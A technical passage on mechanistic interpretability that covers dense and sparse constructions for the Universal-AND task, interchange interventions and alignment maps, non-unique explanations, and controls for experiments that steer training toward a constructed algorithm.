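Comparing weights can also show that training did not produce a particular construction. In the Universal-AND task, a network receives many binary inputs, only a few of which are 1, and must report for every pair whether both are 1. With 100 inputs, there are 4,950 pairs. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) introduced the task, and its main solution is a sparse construction in which each weight into a neuron is 1 with a small probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. For each pair, the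 decoder averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both inputs.

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on this task, typically with 1,000 neurons and three active inputs. Each neuron's weights took only two values, as in the construction, but neither value was zero, so every neuron received every input. Typical values were 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

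For any pair of inputs, the signs of their weights divide the neurons into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, the neurons have these values:

| Inputs | Both weights positive | Only first positive | Only second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

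The decoder adds the values for "both positive" and "both negative", subtracts the other two and multiplies the total by 4. The result is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Other active inputs add noise, which the decoder reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each group.

Newgas explains the preference for dense weights by comparing this noise in the two constructions. With $s$ active inputs and $d$ neurons, its variance grows roughly as $s/(dp)$ in the sparse construction and as $s^2/d$ in the dense one, so the dense one is less noisy overall when $p$ is well below $1/s$. Each of its neurons is noisier, but it averages over many more of them. Weight decay also favours the dense construction, because ten weights of 0.1 have a tenth of the penalty of one weight of 1.

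The argument is approximate and assumes a small $p$. For $m$ inputs and $d$ neurons, the construction sets $p = \log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, $p$ is about 0.67, which is not sparse. The comparison therefore suits much larger networks better than the ones Newgas trained.

In a control experiment, Newgas froze the encoder at random values and trained only the decoder, which learned a similar way of combining the neurons. The two-valued weights lowered the loss only by a constant factor. Much of the network's ability seems to come from having many neurons that respond differently, whatever their exact weights.

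Training does find something like a construction in other cases. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for a code in which both inputs of an AND share a codeword. For example, neurons 4 and 10 might each compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 + x_6 - 1)$ to detect that inputs 3 and 6 are both 1. They trained small networks on logical formulas and recorded only whether each weight was positive, negative or zero. Shared codewords appeared much more often than by chance, and in some networks they could read the whole computation from the weights. A separate codeword for each combination may have been practical because their formulas combine only certain inputs, whereas Universal-AND needs every pair.

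### Swapping values between runs

Weights can look right without showing what each internal value does. An interchange intervention tests this directly. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the target procedure first computes $s = a + b$ and then $s + c$. The designer thinks that a certain group of neurons holds $s$ and tests it as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3). The output should be 6.
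2. Run it on a source input, such as (4, 3, 8), and record the values of the chosen neurons. If they hold $s$, they now represent 7.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the values of those neurons with the recorded ones.
4. Compare the output with the target's prediction, which is 7 + 3 = 10.

Other possibilities predict different outputs:

| What the neurons hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
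| $a + b$ | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| $b + c$ | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| $a + b + c$ | 15 |
| nothing that affects the output | 6 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the output matches the prediction. If the network can only output "yes" or "no", a useless group of neurons can still score about 50%, so the designer should compare the score with chance. The codeword swap in the network with 100 features and 50 neurons was a test of this kind.

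A value may also be spread over several neurons. If one neuron holds $s + c$ and another holds $s - c$, neither holds $s$, but half their sum equals $s$. Researchers handle this with an alignment map $\varphi$, a reversible function that translates the hidden values into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and translate the result back. Distributed alignment search, a common method, uses gradient descent to train the map so that the swaps work as well as possible.

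Even a perfect score shows only that the chosen neurons have the predicted effect. Other parts of the network may also contribute to the output in ways that the target procedure doesn't include. A stricter test also swaps values in those other parts and checks that the output stays the same.

### Training a network to pass the test

Swaps can also be part of training. Interchange intervention training penalises the network whenever its output after a swap differs from the target's prediction. The strict version also penalises the network when swaps in unused parts change the output.

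*InterpBench* (2024) used the strict version to train 85 transformers to imitate programs compiled with Tracr. Another transformer, which has six layers with four attention heads each, imitates a simplified, hand-coded account of how GPT-2 picks the right person's name to complete a sentence. Training continued until every network scored 100% on both the ordinary and the strict measure on held-out inputs. The networks have a known target procedure, and their trained weights make them more realistic test cases than raw Tracr output.

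A pass is weaker evidence, however, when the network was trained to pass that test. The held-out inputs in *InterpBench* were random samples like the training inputs, so they could not reveal a procedure that works only on such inputs. For tasks with a numerical output, *InterpBench* also ignored changes smaller than 0.05, so small leaks could go undetected. Tracr-Injection's letter-counting model, which was also trained with swaps, failed on slightly unfamiliar strings. The designer therefore needs to use other kinds of input, and preferably other kinds of intervention, in the final test.

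### Comparing networks without naming the procedure

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test for whether two networks run the same procedure when the designer cannot say exactly what that procedure is. It treats two descriptions of a procedure as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

They first make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. They then check whether a network's internal values are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, where "similar" means that a linear map can translate one set of values into the other. If both networks run the same procedure, each comparison should go either way about half the time. If $r$ is the share of comparisons in which the network's own variant is at least as close, their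 score, called congruity, is

$1 - |2r - 1|$

This is 1 when $r$ is one half and 0 when the network's own variant is always closer.

Sun and Toneva tried the test on networks whose procedures they knew. They hand-coded six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. For each procedure, they produced 100 networks using a training technique that preserves it. Networks with the same procedure had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how closely related the procedures were.

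On the name-completion task, average congruity was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not fully explain why.

For steering, one of the two networks could be the construction itself. The designer must still know which parts of a network are irrelevant, and a high score doesn't show which procedure the two networks share. Variants of a rival construction would help identify that procedure.

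### When several explanations pass

More than one explanation can often pass these tests, although all of them rely on only one passing. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also counted the possible explanations of its tiny exclusive-or network. Across the two candidate algorithms, it found 159 ways to assign the intermediate steps to groups of neurons that gave perfect interchange accuracy. Starting from the network instead, it found 85 sub-networks that computed exclusive-or on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

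The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

Many of these explanations place the same algorithm in different neurons, so the counts overstate the number of distinct procedures. The test is also unusually easy to pass because exclusive-or has only four inputs, which give 16 pairs of base and source inputs before adding noise. A richer task offers many more chances to catch a wrong explanation.

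A more basic problem is that, without limits on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Their proof assumes that different inputs always give different hidden values, that every layer can still produce every output, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.

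This is because the hidden values then contain all the information in the input, so a complicated enough map can compute each of the algorithm's variables from them. After a swap, the map can translate the result into whatever hidden values make the network give the predicted answer. The map is therefore carrying out the algorithm, and the network only has to produce the output.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can also be learned. They tested a name-completion algorithm that first notes the order in which the two names appear and then picks one. With a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly matched Pythia models of every size while their weights were still random. In a smaller network with random weights, accuracy exceeded 80% on a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal.

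### Restricting the explanation

One reply is to allow only simple maps. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. But the maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can itself contribute to the score. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that linear maps can connect unrelated features to imitate the variable researchers are looking for. In one grammar task, a more flexible type of linear map could make a subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural.

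Simple maps can also miss real variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, although it reports no known case of this in a pretrained large language model. It argues that the permitted maps should depend on the purpose of the explanation.

Testing the map on new inputs provides another check. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. They proved that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on other inputs. A designer can also fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If the score is just as high there, it probably comes from the map rather than from anything the trained network learned.

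Some researchers question whether the explanation has to be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers the view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. That may be enough for some purposes, but a designer who needs the target procedure to handle unfamiliar inputs has to rule out other procedures that would handle those inputs differently. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't a sound way to do this, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm.

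Several circuits may also be versions of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that had different parts but were functionally interchangeable. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Non-uniqueness therefore occurs outside toy networks too, but its extent depends on the model and the question.

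*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where a network represents each variable. A designer, unlike someone explaining a finished network, can specify this before training. In the additive name network, for example, the designer knows which athletes each neuron should respond to and can write down the predicted result of every swap in advance. The network is much less likely to pass by accident when the test involves no search for neurons or maps. If training has moved the variables elsewhere, the network will fail this test even though it may still use the intended procedure, and the designer will have to search for the variables after all.

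### Controls for a steering experiment

Even if the trained network clearly runs the target procedure, the steering may not be the reason. Several controls can separate the possible causes:

| Control | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The same network from ordinary random weights | Would training find the procedure anyway? |
| A start near a rival procedure | Does the choice of starting procedure matter, and can the tests tell the two apart? |
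| A random start with matched weight statistics | Would weights of the same size and sparsity have been enough? |
| Several seeds for each kind of start | Could the result be luck? |
| Inputs on which the procedures disagree | Does the network behave like the target or only give the same answers in training? |

Training from starting weights near a rival algorithm checks both the steering and the tests. If the network still learns the target algorithm, the exact starting weights mattered little. If it keeps using the rival algorithm but passes the tests for the target, the tests are too weak.

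For a matched random start, the designer can shuffle each neuron's constructed weights. In the additive name network, each neuron would still have eight weights of 1 and eight of 0, but its first names would no longer belong with its last names. In a similar control, Lee and colleagues copied only simple weight statistics from their automata-trained model and lost most of the benefit. However, shuffling changes which directions a weight matrix stretches most. A random rotation keeps the amounts of stretching but changes the individual weights, so a careful experiment may need both controls.

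The number of seeds needed depends on how often the unsteered network learns the intended algorithm. If it does so half the time, three successful steered runs in a row would happen by luck one time in eight, and five in a row one time in 32. The designer should also report the steered runs that failed.

The procedures may disagree only on inputs outside the original task. The two name constructions agree on all 64 pairs, but they give different answers when the inputs for "Babe" and "Ruth" are each 0.5 instead of 1. In the additive network, each total is at most 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so no neuron fires and the answer is "not famous". In the subtractive network, the scores still cancel and the answer is "famous". A trained network's answer to such an input is a useful clue but not proof, because training never required any particular answer there. A slightly different bias could change the answer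 without changing the procedure, so the designer should also test swaps on ordinary inputs.

### What a match after steering does not show

A steered network that passes every test shows that the architecture can run the target procedure and that this kind of training can produce a network that does so. Training from an ordinary start may still not lead to the procedure. In Shaw and colleagues' parity experiments, for example, networks could learn a left-to-right program from traces, but ordinary training did not produce it.

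When researchers use a steered network as a model of ordinary ones, unsteered runs have to pass the same tests before the results can support a claim about ordinary training. Von Oswald and colleagues' attention layer can support such a claim for its own small task, because it started from small random weights. If they had started it at weights constructed to implement gradient descent, its match with gradient descent would have shown only that training stayed there.
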